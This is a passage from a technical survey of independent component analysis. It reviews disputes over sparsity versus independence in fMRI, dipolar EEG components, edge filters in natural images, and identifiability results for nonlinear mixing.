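Researchers can compare ICA's components with the true sources in a simulation, but rarely in real recordings. They have therefore looked for indirect evidence of what ICA recovers when the sources are probably dependent. In brain imaging, this led to a dispute about whether independence matters at all.

### Sparse maps in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, as an indirect sign of neural activity. In the usual linear model, the signal at time $t$ in voxel $v$ is

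$$X(t,v) = \sum_\ell M_\ell(t)\,C_\ell(v),$$

where the map $C_\ell$ gives the location of a pattern of activity and $M_\ell$ gives its time course. Spatial ICA treats the voxels as samples and looks for maps that are independent across voxels. Physiology gives no reason to expect such maps. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argue that the two most widely used algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, work on brain scans because the maps are sparse, meaning that each involves only a small share of the voxels.

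Daubechies and colleagues began with scans of volunteers who looked at faces, houses, cats, several kinds of object and scrambled images. The brain's responses to these categories overlap heavily. On a full recording, Infomax and FastICA each returned one component that followed the alternation between pictures and rest, and none that was specific to a category. The researchers then regrouped the scans so that each dataset contained only one category. Classification based on the resulting maps was 89 percent accurate for Infomax and 82 percent for FastICA, compared with 96 percent for the original analysis, which did not use ICA. They conclude that the algorithms capture fine spatial detail even though independence is "surely violated". But the regrouping had already separated the categories, so this test does not show that ICA can separate overlapping maps.

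Their synthetic data test separation directly. Each map is a square of 100 by 100 voxels. Values inside a rectangular box come from an activation distribution with mean 2, and values outside it come from a background distribution with mean −1 and scale 1. Both distributions are logistic, a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. One box covers 15 percent of the square and the other 20 percent. The maps are independent if the boxes overlap on exactly 3 percent of the square, because $0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.03$. They are dependent if the boxes are disjoint, because a voxel that is active in one map is then never active in the other. The inputs to the algorithms were the mixtures $0.5C_1 + 0.5C_2$ and $0.3C_1 + 0.7C_2$.

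| Boxes | Scale of activation values | Maps | Infomax and FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 1 | Independent | Both succeed |
| Overlapping | 0.5 | Independent | Both fail |
| Disjoint | 1 | Dependent | Both succeed |
| Disjoint | 0.5 | Dependent | Both succeed |

With the narrower activation values, both algorithms failed on independent maps but succeeded on dependent ones. A slower ICA algorithm that learns the source distributions from the data separated the independent maps but did less well on the disjoint ones.

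Daubechies and colleagues then varied the size of the boxes and slid one across the square, again with the narrower activation values. When the boxes covered 4 and 5 percent of the square, both algorithms succeeded at every position, even when the boxes overlapped a lot. With the larger boxes, FastICA did best when the maps were independent, and Infomax succeeded only when the boxes overlapped little or not at all. Box size therefore affected the results much more than independence did.

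Daubechies and colleagues also ran a version of this experiment on three people. Each person watched two flickering checkerboard wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disk. When the wedges overlap by 40 degrees, they are independent within the disk, because each wedge covers a third of the disk and a third of the other wedge. The visual cortex roughly preserves these proportions. They compared this arrangement with separate wedges and with a larger overlap, and found at most a marginal benefit from independence. Including more of the brain in the analysis, which makes the active region a smaller share of the voxels, helped most.

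### The source density built into the algorithm

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, dispute this interpretation. They point out that changing the size of a box also changes the distribution of values in the map. In ICA, a source is the whole map, including the background, so its distribution is a mixture of the activation and background distributions. Daubechies and colleagues had matched Infomax's built-in density to the activation values alone.

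The excess kurtosis of this mixture explains much of the table. When the activation values have scale 1, the two maps have excess kurtoses of about 0.78 and 0.60. At scale 0.5, these drop to 0.24 and 0.07, and the distributions have two peaks. The version of FastICA that Daubechies and colleagues used searches for extreme kurtosis, and 0.07 is close to the 0.05 or so expected by chance with 10,000 samples. Their version of Infomax assumes a distribution with a single peak and heavy tails, which doesn't match these maps.

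Calhoun and colleagues repeated the experiment with sources that were always independent, so that only the source distribution varied. They used 100 datasets, each with its own random mixing matrix. They also tested two algorithms that Daubechies and colleagues had not: a version of Infomax that assumes light tails, and ICA-EBM, which adapts to the source distributions. Their error measure is 0 for perfect separation and 1 for outputs that mix the two sources equally, and they count anything below 0.1 as good.

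| Share of map that is active | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, heavy tails | Infomax, light tails | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5% | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 15–20% | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 48–50% | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| About 95% | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The two versions of Infomax differ only in the density they assume, and each fails badly where the other does well. On the maps that are about half active, the heavy-tailed version had an error of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, so it returned nearly equal mixtures of the two sources every time. This is the same failure as in the two-transmitter example, and more data would not correct it. ICA-EBM separated the sources in all four cases.

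Calhoun and colleagues consider the last row a direct contradiction of the sparsity claim, because Infomax and FastICA did best when 95 percent of the map was active, which is not sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. But ICA centres the data, so most values in such a map end up close to zero and the few background values lie far away, which is sparse in the ordinary sense. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. The last row therefore rules out a small active area as the explanation, but not a preference for values that are mostly near the mean and occasionally far from it.

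Both algorithms succeeded on disjoint boxes with narrow activation values but failed on overlapping ones, even though each map has exactly the same distribution in both cases. A mismatch in the source density therefore doesn't explain the difference either. Infomax and FastICA score each output separately, so the true maps get almost the same score in both cases. The scores differ slightly because whitening removes a correlation of about −0.065 between the disjoint maps. The difference in success must come from the competing mixtures, whose distributions depend on how the boxes overlap, so in this example dependence between the sources made them easier to find.

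### Two sources that share a switch

The role of dependence is easier to work out in another example from Daubechies and colleagues. A hidden switch is on half the time. While it is on, sources $s_a$ and $s_b$ are Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. While it is off, the two standard deviations are swapped. Infomax and FastICA both recover the two directions. Daubechies and colleagues describe the components as Gaussian and argue that, since ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, the algorithms must have succeeded because only one source is large at a time.

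Calhoun and colleagues reply that the sources are not Gaussian. Each is a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and in their simulation the excess kurtoses were 3.1 and 3.5. They also argue that the sources are not sparse, since each is large for about half of the samples. They are right about the kurtosis, which is about 2.9 in theory. But the two sources are not independent, because the same switch determines whether each one is drawn from its wide or its narrow Gaussian.

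The equal mixture $(s_a + s_b)/\sqrt2$ has a variance of $(1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505$ whether the shared switch is on or off, so it is exactly Gaussian. If the sources had the same kurtosis but were independent, the mixture would have an excess kurtosis of about 1.4. Dependence removes this non-Gaussianity from the mixture without changing the sources' own distributions, which makes the sources easier to distinguish from the mixture by their non-Gaussianity. By Cardoso's identity, the most non-Gaussian pair of whitened outputs is also the least dependent pair. ICA therefore selects the most independent outputs available here, although they are far from independent.

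Daubechies and colleagues are right that Infomax and FastICA, as they ran them, can fail on independent sources and succeed on dependent ones. Calhoun and colleagues accept both facts and say that ICA researchers already knew them. The claim that the algorithms' success depends on a small active area is wrong. Calhoun and colleagues' title claim, that ICA selects for maximal independence, is true of ICA's objective and of algorithms that estimate the source densities well. When an algorithm assumes a fixed density, the fit to that density can outweigh independence, as it did when the heavy-tailed Infomax mixed the half-active maps.

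The experiment with the wedges does not settle the question for real scans. Including more inactive voxels makes a map sparser, but it also makes the tails heavier, which better matches Infomax's density. Including them helped Infomax slightly more than FastICA, as expected if the density mismatch was the problem. Daubechies and colleagues also report that their density-learning algorithm did less well on the scans. Calhoun and colleagues object that this claim came without evidence, and cite later work in which flexible algorithms did better on fMRI than Infomax and FastICA. Their own box experiments used only independent sources, so they do not show how a flexible algorithm would handle dependent maps.

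### Scalp recordings and dipoles

Neither side in the fMRI dispute knew the true maps in an ordinary scan. Electroencephalography (EEG) results can be checked against physics, which constrains the scalp map that a single source can produce. When neurons in a small patch of cortex are active in near-synchrony, they produce scalp voltages close to those of a single current dipole, which is like a tiny battery with a position and a direction. The voltages from different patches also add linearly, as ICA assumes.

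In *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012) used this fact to compare 22 algorithms. Their data came from 13 people performing a memory task, with 71 channels and about 300,000 samples per person. For each algorithm, they measured how much mutual information it removed from the channels. They also found the dipole that best fitted each component's scalp map, and counted the components whose misfit was below 10 percent of the map's variance. The algorithms had no information about electrode positions, so they could not have favoured dipolar maps directly.

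| Method | Mutual information removed (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Infomax | 43.07 | 41.6% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| SONS | 41.76 | 37.5% |
| eeA | 39.98 | 27.4% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

AMICA, which models each component's distribution flexibly, removed the most mutual information and produced the most near-dipolar components of any ICA algorithm. Across 18 of the 22 methods, the share of near-dipolar components rose almost linearly with the mutual information removed. With a stricter misfit limit of 5 percent, the relationship had an $r^2$ of 0.96. When Delorme and colleagues analysed each person's data separately, the slope was positive for 12 of the 13 people, with an average $r^2$ of 0.64.

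Even PCA, which only removes correlations, achieved 97 percent of AMICA's reduction in mutual information. Yet on average only 3 of its 71 components were near-dipolar, compared with 34 for AMICA. Components can therefore look very different after only a small improvement in independence.

The strong correlation depends on which methods are included. Delorme and colleagues had a good reason to leave out sphering, a form of whitening that keeps each component centred on one electrode. Its maps look like dipoles by construction, so a dipolar map does not prove that a component is a real source. Their reason for leaving out SONS, eeA and ERICA, that these removed less mutual information than sphering, is less convincing because the same was true of six methods they kept. ERICA removed the least mutual information, yet had a larger share of near-dipolar components than FastICA. With the 10 percent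 limit, $r^2$ is 0.93 for the 18 methods and falls to 0.02 if SONS, eeA and ERICA are added back.

Delorme and colleagues suggest that the default settings of these three algorithms may not suit recordings with many channels. If so, the relationship may still hold among algorithms that work properly on EEG. But several of the 18 remaining methods are variants of one another, so they don't provide 18 independent tests of it.

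The percentages may not be typical of other recordings because of how Delorme and colleagues chose participants. They picked 14 of 23 people by how good their earlier ICA results looked, half as better examples and half as poorer ones. They judged quality partly by the number of dipole-like maps, and later dropped one person for whom every algorithm did badly. Some near-dipolar components also come from eyes, muscles or a noisy electrode rather than the brain. The dipole fits used a simple spherical head model, which adds some error to every method's score.

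Even so, this is better evidence than repeatability or agreement between algorithms, because it compares components with something not used in the fit. *Neurophysiologic Characterization of Resting State Connectivity Abnormalities in Schizophrenia Patients* says that findings like these are often taken as evidence that ICA of EEG is physiologically valid. They support the view that many components correspond to compact sources, but they do not show that any particular component does, or that the sources are independent.

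### Edge filters in photographs

In photographs, too, ICA finds components that look meaningful but reduces dependence only slightly. The samples are small patches of the image. Each component is a filter, a set of weights that turns the pixels of a patch into one number. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, credit Olshausen and Field (1996) and Bell and Sejnowski (1997) with showing that sparse coding and ICA produce filters that respond to edges at a particular position and orientation. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond similarly, which many researchers saw as support for the idea that the brain encodes images efficiently by removing redundancy.

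The similarity between the two methods' results is expected. Daubechies and colleagues explain that if each source has a density proportional to $e^{-\alpha|s|}$ and the data contain Gaussian noise, the most probable sources minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on $\sum|s|$, which is the sparse coding objective. ICA with a heavy-tailed density and sparse coding therefore make nearly the same assumption about the sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that the assumption is true.

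If efficient coding explains the edge filters, they should remove much more dependence than other filters. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, tested this on patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels by comparing ICA with PCA, other decorrelating methods and a randomly chosen whitening basis. Although their filters look very different, the decorrelating methods differed by 5 percent or less in how much mutual information they removed. The extra gain from ICA was always less than 2 percent.

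Other groups had reported gains ranging from under 5 percent to over 100 percent. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, tried to resolve the conflict by applying an optimised ICA algorithm to the colour images that had given the largest gain. They scaled each linear transformation to preserve volume, which leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so they only had to compare the entropies of the individual outputs. On this measure, ICA removed about 3 percent more redundancy than a random decorrelating transformation, for both colour and greyscale images. ICA did worse than PCA in a compression test that measured reconstruction error at a given number of bits.

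Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a spherical distribution with only two parameters to the whitened patches, and it described them better than the ICA model did. The spherical distribution has no preferred directions, so it contains no information about edges. They conclude that removing redundancy is unlikely to be the reason neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular orientations.

Whitened patches cannot be exactly spherical. If they were, ICA would return arbitrary filters, but Eichhorn and colleagues report that it very reliably finds localised, oriented ones. The best rotation is therefore a real property of the images, even though it improves the objective very little. As the EEG results show, components can be meaningful even when the gain is only a few percent. However, the image filters can't be checked against anything comparable to the dipole used for EEG components.

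### Dependence through contrast

The outputs of edge filters are still dependent because they share a scale that varies from patch to patch, and no linear transformation removes this kind of dependence. Nearly all filters respond weakly to a patch of clear sky, while many respond strongly to a patch of foliage, some positively and others negatively. Lyu and Simoncelli note that the size of one filter's response predicts the variance of nearby filters' responses.

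They propose a nonlinear step, radial Gaussianization, to remove it. After whitening, each patch is a point at some distance $r$ from the origin. The method keeps the point's direction and changes its distance to

$$g(r) = F_\chi^{-1}\big(F_r(r)\big),$$

where $F_r(r)$ is the fraction of points closer than $r$, and $F_\chi$ is the same function for a standard Gaussian in as many dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, the point at the median distance moves to a distance of 1.18, and the point at the 99th percentile moves to 3.03. If the whitened data are spherical, the result is a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent. The step brings high-contrast patches closer to the rest, much like the way neurons in the visual system adjust their sensitivity to the local contrast.

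Lyu and Simoncelli tested radial Gaussianization on greyscale photographs, after taking logarithms and subtracting the local average brightness. For pairs of pixels close together, PCA removed about 20 percent of the mutual information that remained, and ICA removed no more. Radial Gaussianization removed nearly all of it for pairs less than 16 pixels apart. These percentages are not comparable with those of Eichhorn and colleagues, who started from the original pixels, because subtracting local brightness already removes a lot of correlation.

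Radial Gaussianization loses its advantage over larger areas. Pixels further apart are closer to independent, but each still has a heavy-tailed distribution, so a spherical model is wrong for them. Beyond about 16 pixels, radial Gaussianization could increase the dependence between a pair. ICA gave a modest improvement over PCA at separations of 12 to 32 pixels, where neither model fits well. For blocks of pixels, the benefit of radial Gaussianization was large at 3 by 3 and faded as the blocks grew to 15 by 15. The joint distribution of nearby pixels in a photograph therefore appears roughly spherical, and it becomes more like that of independent sources as the pixels get further apart.

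Lyu and Simoncelli compared their method, radial Gaussianization, with divisive normalization, a standard model that divides a neuron's response by the pooled responses of its neighbours. On 5 by 5 pixel blocks from one image, divisive normalization removed 0.17 bits of dependence per pixel and radial Gaussianization removed 0.26.

### High kurtosis without edges

Varying contrast also weakens the argument that edge filters are special because their outputs have high kurtosis. Baddeley (1996) objected that images produce high kurtosis only because contrast differs from place to place. If a filter's weights sum to zero, it ignores overall brightness, and its outputs roughly follow a mixture of narrow distributions from smooth regions and wide ones from textured regions. Lyu and Simoncelli cite his observation that even filters with random weights have high-kurtosis outputs if the weights sum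 to zero.

Suppose, as the ICA model assumes, that a patch of 15 by 15 pixels is a mixture of 225 independent sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 10. A projection that weights them all equally would have an excess kurtosis of only $10/225$, or about 0.04. A shared scale, by contrast, adds the same amount of kurtosis in every direction, however many sources there are.

Baddeley also argued that maximising kurtosis leads to implausible filters. Of all the filters he tested, the one with the highest kurtosis was the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and it had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. He concluded that high kurtosis is weak evidence that a filter detects interesting structure.

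Lyu and Simoncelli tested how much of the kurtosis is due to contrast by comparing real whitened patches with two artificial datasets. In the first, they kept the length of each patch but randomised its direction. In the second, they kept the distribution of each ICA output but made the outputs independent. They then measured the kurtosis of at least 900,000 random projections of each dataset. The average for the real patches was close to that for the data with random directions, and well above that for the independent data. Most of the kurtosis along a typical direction is therefore due to contrast, as Baddeley argued.

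But the kurtosis of the real patches varied more across directions than it did in the data with random directions, and chance does not account for the difference. So some directions have structure that varying contrast cannot produce.

Another reply to Baddeley's objection is to look for edges after removing variations in contrast. Lyu and Simoncelli report preliminary observations that images still contain higher-order structure after local radial Gaussianization, and that ICA or sparse coding of the Gaussianized images can still produce oriented filters. They don't measure the strength of this remaining structure. If the result holds up, varying contrast explains most of the high kurtosis but not the orientation of the filters.

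## Mixing that is not linear

Unlike dependence between sources, nonlinear mixing changes the equation $x = As$ itself, to $x = f(s)$, where $f$ is unknown. Even if the sources are independent, independence is too weak a condition to recover them by searching over nonlinear functions instead of matrices.

### Independent components that are not sources

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain the problem with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take two recordings, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Keep $x_1$ as the first component and let the second be

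$$z = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Suppose two recordings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are mixtures of the sources. Let $z$ be the fraction of the $x_2$ values occurring with a given $x_1$ that are lower than the observed $x_2$, so $z = 0.8$ if $x_2$ is higher than 80 percent of them. Whatever $x_1$ is, $z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $x_1$. The pair $(x_1, z)$ would pass any test of independence, even though $x_1$ is still an unprocessed mixture of the sources. The same construction works if the analyst first replaces $x_1$ with another function of the two recordings, so almost any function of the data can be an "independent component".

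Non-Gaussian sources do not help here as they do in linear ICA, because applying an increasing function to a component can give it any continuous distribution without making it depend on the others. The false components can therefore have the same distributions as the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure.

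Two independent standard Gaussian sources have a joint distribution that stays the same after any rotation. It also stays the same under a nonlinear function that rotates each point by an angle depending on its distance from the origin, because each circle around the origin maps to itself and its points stay evenly spread. No amount of data can therefore reveal that the points have moved. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) uses a version in which the angle rises smoothly from zero at the origin to 105 degrees at radius 0.71, then falls back to zero at radius 1. About 39 percent of the points lie within radius 1.

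The same construction works for other distributions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* discusses a "rotated-Gaussian" map, which converts each source to a Gaussian variable, rotates the pair, and converts the results back to the original distributions. For example, if both sources are uniform between 0 and 1, the point $(0.9, 0.5)$ becomes $(1.28, 0)$ after the conversion to Gaussians, $(0.91, 0.91)$ after a 45-degree rotation, and $(0.82, 0.82)$ after the conversion back. The new coordinates are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both sources.

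Recovering the sources therefore takes further information. One place to find it is the order of the samples, which Darmois's construction does not use. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2016 and 2017 that certain kinds of temporal structure make the sources identifiable. Another approach is to restrict $f$. Taleb and Jutten showed in 1999 that the sources are identifiable under weak conditions if each sensor applies its own invertible distortion to a linear mixture. This result covers a microphone that compresses loud sounds, but not one that cuts them off at a fixed level, because the cutoff cannot be inverted. Zhang and Chan (2008), in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, propose choosing the solution whose mixing is closest to linear.

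Linear ICA imposes the strictest restriction because it considers only matrices. This rules out Darmois's component $z$ unless $z$ is linear in the data. But if the true mixing is nonlinear, no matrix undoes it exactly, and the question is how far the best available directions are from the true ones.

### Slightly nonlinear mixing

Buchholz and Schölkopf answer this for mixing that is nearly linear,

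$$x = As + \eta\,h(s),$$

where the sources are independent with mean zero and variance one, $h$ is a nonlinear function and $\eta$ is a small number. They define $A$ as the matrix that best predicts $x$ from $s$ by linear regression, so $h(s)$ is uncorrelated with the sources. The "true directions" are the ones that would recover the sources if the data were just $As$.

Their theorem concerns smooth, symmetric contrast functions $G$ that do not grow too fast, such as log-cosh and the fourth power. For small enough $\eta$, the contrast has a local optimum within a distance of order $\eta$ of each true direction. The outputs $\hat s$ at these optima satisfy

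$$\mathrm{MCC}(\hat s, s) \ge 1 - C\eta^2.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the mixing matrix, the number of sources, their distributions and the contrast.

Buchholz and Schölkopf also derive the direction of the error. Suppose $A$ is the identity matrix, so that without the distortion each recording would be one source. Near source $j$, the optimal output is then proportional to $x_j + \sum_{i\ne j}\varepsilon_i x_i$. To first order in $\eta$, the unwanted weights are

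$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\eta\,v_i}{\alpha_j},\qquad v_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i(s)\,g(s_j)] + \mathbb{E}[h_j(s)\,g'(s_j)\,s_i],\qquad \alpha_j = \mathbb{E}[s_j\,g(s_j) - g'(s_j)],$$

where $g$ is the slope of $G$ and $g'$ is the slope of $g$. The numerator measures how strongly the distortion pushes the direction towards source $i$. The denominator measures how sharply the contrast changes when the direction turns away from source $j$. If the contrast is nearly flat there, even a weak push moves the optimum a long way. For a general mixing matrix, $A^{-1}h$ replaces $h$, so a nearly singular matrix can greatly magnify the distortion.

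### A worked example

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent uniform variables with mean zero and variance one, and let

$$x_1 = s_1 + \eta\,(s_2^3 - 1.8\,s_2),\qquad x_2 = s_2.$$

The second recording is already the source $s_2$, so an analyst looking for $s_2$ would want ICA to give $x_1$ a weight of zero. The term $-1.8\,s_2$ makes the distortion uncorrelated with $s_2$, because $s_2$ is uniform with a fourth moment of 1.8.

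Using the fourth power as the contrast, consider the output $y = x_2 + \varepsilon x_1$. Its standardised fourth moment is approximately

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[y^4]}{\mathbb{E}[y^2]^2} \approx 1.8 + 2.469\,\eta\,\varepsilon + 2.4\,\varepsilon^2.$$

The middle term appears because the distortion, though uncorrelated with $s_2$, is correlated with $s_2^3$. Uniform sources have negative excess kurtosis, so ICA looks for a minimum, which is at

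$$\varepsilon = -\frac{2.469}{4.8}\,\eta = -0.514\,\eta.$$

The general formula gives the same result, with $v_1 = 2.469$ and $\alpha_2 = -4.8$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the direction for $s_2$ tilts by about 3 degrees, although the distortion accounts for only 0.6 percent of the variance of $x_1$.

The direction for $s_1$ does not tilt to first order, so the two optima are no longer perpendicular. Algorithms that require perpendicular directions therefore cannot return both optima. At $\eta = 0.1$, both directions tilt by 3 degrees if the search finds the direction for $s_2$ first, and by about 1.5 degrees if it finds the two jointly. If it starts with $s_1$, it recovers $s_2$ almost exactly.

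The tilt also depends on the contrast. For log-cosh it is about $-0.64\,\eta$ instead of $-0.514\,\eta$, a difference of less than one degree at $\eta = 0.1$. Comparing contrasts would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of nonlinearity unless the dataset were large.

The MCC understates the mixing, as it does with correlated sources. At the two separate optima it is about $1 - 0.22\,\eta^2$, or 0.998 at $\eta = 0.1$, because a small tilt lowers a correlation by only about half the square of the tilt angle.

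### Sources that are nearly Gaussian

With the fourth-power contrast, $\alpha_j$ is four times the source's excess kurtosis. For a Gaussian source, $\alpha_j$ is zero for every contrast, so the tilt formula does not apply. A nearly Gaussian source is identifiable when the mixing is exactly linear, but a small distortion can rotate its estimated direction by a large angle.

Suppose $s_2$ is the sum of ten independent uniform variables, rescaled to variance one. Its excess kurtosis is $-0.12$ instead of $-1.2$. If the distortion is again cubic in $s_2$, uncorrelated with it and as large as before, the formula gives a tilt of $-14.6\,\eta$, which is 28 times larger. At $\eta = 0.1$ the tilt would be more than 80 degrees, far too large for a first-order approximation. The theorem still holds for this source, but only for much smaller $\eta$.

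Under Comon's theorem, a source is either Gaussian or not, and this source counts as non-Gaussian. In practice, though, its non-Gaussianity has to be large compared with the nonlinear distortion as well as the sampling noise.

### Local optima

The theorem shows that good optima exist near the true directions, and that gradient ascent or descent converges to them if it starts close enough. It does not rule out other optima or guarantee that an algorithm starting from a random point will find the good ones. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that linear ICA has the same gap between what the data determine and what an algorithm can find. Stronger results exist for kurtosis with exactly linear mixing under additional assumptions, and Buchholz and Schölkopf expect them to extend to slightly nonlinear mixing.

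Their simulation tests only the local claim. They generated a million samples from sources with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and added a cubic distortion. They started FastICA at the true directions, which a real analyst would not know. The errors roughly followed the theory for small $\eta$ but were of order one by about $\eta = 0.1$. The distortion has a much milder effect in the uniform example at the same value of $\eta$. The difference could come from the extreme values produced by cubing a heavy-tailed variable, or from random mixing matrices that may be close to singular. The distortion may therefore be "small enough" only when $\eta$ is well below 0.1.

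Schell's separation method has a guarantee with explicit error bounds that covers mild nonlinearity and noise as well as dependence between sources. Buchholz and Schölkopf study only nonlinear mixing of perfectly independent sources, but their theorem applies to contrast functions already in common use and predicts which way the recovered directions will turn.

### Robust and brittle identifiability

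A class of mixing functions can be identifiable in theory but not in practice. Buchholz and Schölkopf give piecewise linear functions as an example. If the sources are Gaussian and $f$ is piecewise linear, earlier work shows that the data determine $f$ up to a linear transformation. But a piecewise linear function with enough pieces can approximate the radius-dependent rotation arbitrarily closely. Its output is then almost exactly Gaussian, so only tiny deviations from a Gaussian distribution distinguish it from data with no mixing.

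This kind of identifiability has been called brittle. It arises whenever a class of functions is identifiable but can approximate functions outside the class that are not identifiable. Polynomials have the same weakness. The identifiability theorems are correct, but an arbitrarily small error in the model or data can make them irrelevant.

Buchholz and Schölkopf trained a piecewise linear network to approximate the radius-dependent rotation, with a mean squared error below 0.001, and passed Gaussian samples through it. They then trained a variational autoencoder on the output. This model uses one network to encode data as variables it assumes to be Gaussian and another to decode them. They started the autoencoder at the correct solution, but training moved it to an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation or reflection that is the same everywhere. Training favored this simpler function,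 which explained the data about equally well. This is a single two-dimensional demonstration, but it shows that training may not end at the correct solution even when it starts there.

Their example of robust identifiability uses local isometries, functions that preserve small distances, such as bending a sheet of paper without stretching it. In 2021 Horan, Richardson and Weiss proved that independent non-Gaussian sources are identifiable if the mixing is a local isometry. When two local isometries explain the same data, applying one and then undoing the other gives a local isometry of the source space, and this must be a rigid motion. Comon's theorem then determines the remaining rotation. The radius-dependent rotation isn't a counterexample because it is far from isometric, stretching some small distances about 14-fold near a radius of 0.94.

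Buchholz and Schölkopf extend this result to functions that are only approximately isometric. At each point they compute

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\sigma_i - 1)^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which $f$ stretches small distances in different directions. They do the same for the inverse of $f$ and combine the values over the whole source space into a single number, $\Theta$. A 10 percent stretch in one direction contributes 0.1 at that point.

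The proof uses a theorem about elastic materials. If every small piece of a solid block is almost unstretched, then the pieces have all rotated by nearly the same angle and the whole block has moved almost rigidly. With as many sensors as sources, near-isometric mixing is therefore nearly linear. ICA can run on the data directly, and its good local optima satisfy $\mathrm{MCC} \ge 1 - C\,\Theta^2$. The result requires sources with a bounded, connected range and a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in that range.

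If there are more sensors than sources, the data can lie on a curled surface, like a rolled sheet of paper. Linear ICA on the raw data may then fail, even if distances between nearby points are unchanged. Curved features in language-model activations pose the same difficulty. The guarantee applies only after the surface is flattened with the most isometric map available. Finding that map is a hard optimisation problem, and the theorem assumes that the analyst knows the surface exactly. Local isometries can approximate any smooth surface if they are allowed to wrinkle finely enough, so Buchholz and Schölkopf expect that noisy or limited data would also require a penalty on sharp bends. The result is robust to slight stretching, but without that penalty it is not robust to errors in the surface.

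### Many nonlinear mixtures of the same sources

Extra sensors can also make the problem easier. Buchholz and Schölkopf show that certain random functions become closer to isometric as the number of sensors grows. Isomura and Toyoizumi (2018), in *On the achievability of blind source separation for high-dimensional nonlinear source mixtures*, prove a related result for the ordinary pipeline of reducing the dimension with PCA and then applying linear ICA.

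They assume that $N_s$ independent sources produce the data through a two-layer network,

$$x = B\,f(As + a),$$

where $f$ now acts on each of $N_f$ hidden units separately. The entries of $A$ and the offsets $a$ are random Gaussian numbers. The number of sensors equals $N_f$, which must be much larger than $N_s$, and $N_s$ must itself be large. The matrix $B$ must be "sufficiently isotropic", meaning that it does not shrink some directions drastically relative to others.

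Each hidden unit receives a sum of many sources, which is roughly Gaussian. The unit's output is the sum of a part that is linear in the sources and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. Even if $f$ returns only the sign of its input, the linear part accounts for $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of the output's variance. The linear parts of all the units lie in the same $N_s$ dimensions, whereas the remainders are almost uncorrelated across units and spread over all $N_f$ dimensions.

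PCA can therefore find the linear part by its larger variance. With 100 sources and 10,000 hidden units, the linear part has eigenvalues of order 100 and the remainder has eigenvalues of order 1. Keeping the first 100 principal components removes most of the remainder and leaves an almost linear mixture for ICA to separate.

For symmetric sources and an odd function $f$, Isomura and Toyoizumi derive the remaining error. For the sign function and a random Gaussian $B$, their formula gives a mean squared error per source of about

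$$1.14\,\frac{N_s}{N_f} + \frac{1}{2N_s}.$$

With 100 sources and 10,000 sensors, the formula gives an error of 0.016, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99 with each true source. With 1,000 sensors, the error is 0.12 and the correlation is about 0.94. Adding sensors reduces only the first term, so the error levels off at roughly $N_s^2$ sensors. Simulations with uniformly distributed sources followed this pattern, though the formula overestimated the error when there were only ten sources. The pipeline also worked when $f$ cubed its input or set negative values to zero.

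The method fails if $f$ leaves no linear part to find. For example, if the hidden units square their inputs and there are no offsets, reversing the signs of all the sources leaves the data unchanged. If the sources are also symmetric, the outputs are uncorrelated with every source, however many sensors there are. The final ICA step also has its usual weaknesses. In the example with 10,000 sensors, the leftover distortion has a standard deviation of about 0.13 per source, which could still change the estimated direction of a nearly Gaussian source considerably.

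Isomura and Toyoizumi emphasise that their two-layer network can represent any mapping if it has enough hidden units, but PCA and ICA may not be able to undo every mapping it can represent. Representing a particular function requires adjusting $B$ to fit it, and the adjusted $B$ may lose the isotropy that the guarantee requires. Their result applies to a large class of random mixtures, in which the nonlinear parts tend to cancel, but not to mappings whose nonlinearity is concentrated in a few strong directions, which PCA would keep.

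## Sparse dictionaries with correlated or nested features

Sparse coding does not assume that features are independent, and some of its guarantees hold for any data, including data with correlated features. These guarantees concern only how well a dictionary reconstructs the data. They do not ensure that it recovers the features, because a dictionary can reconstruct data perfectly with atoms that match no feature.

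### Guarantees for any data

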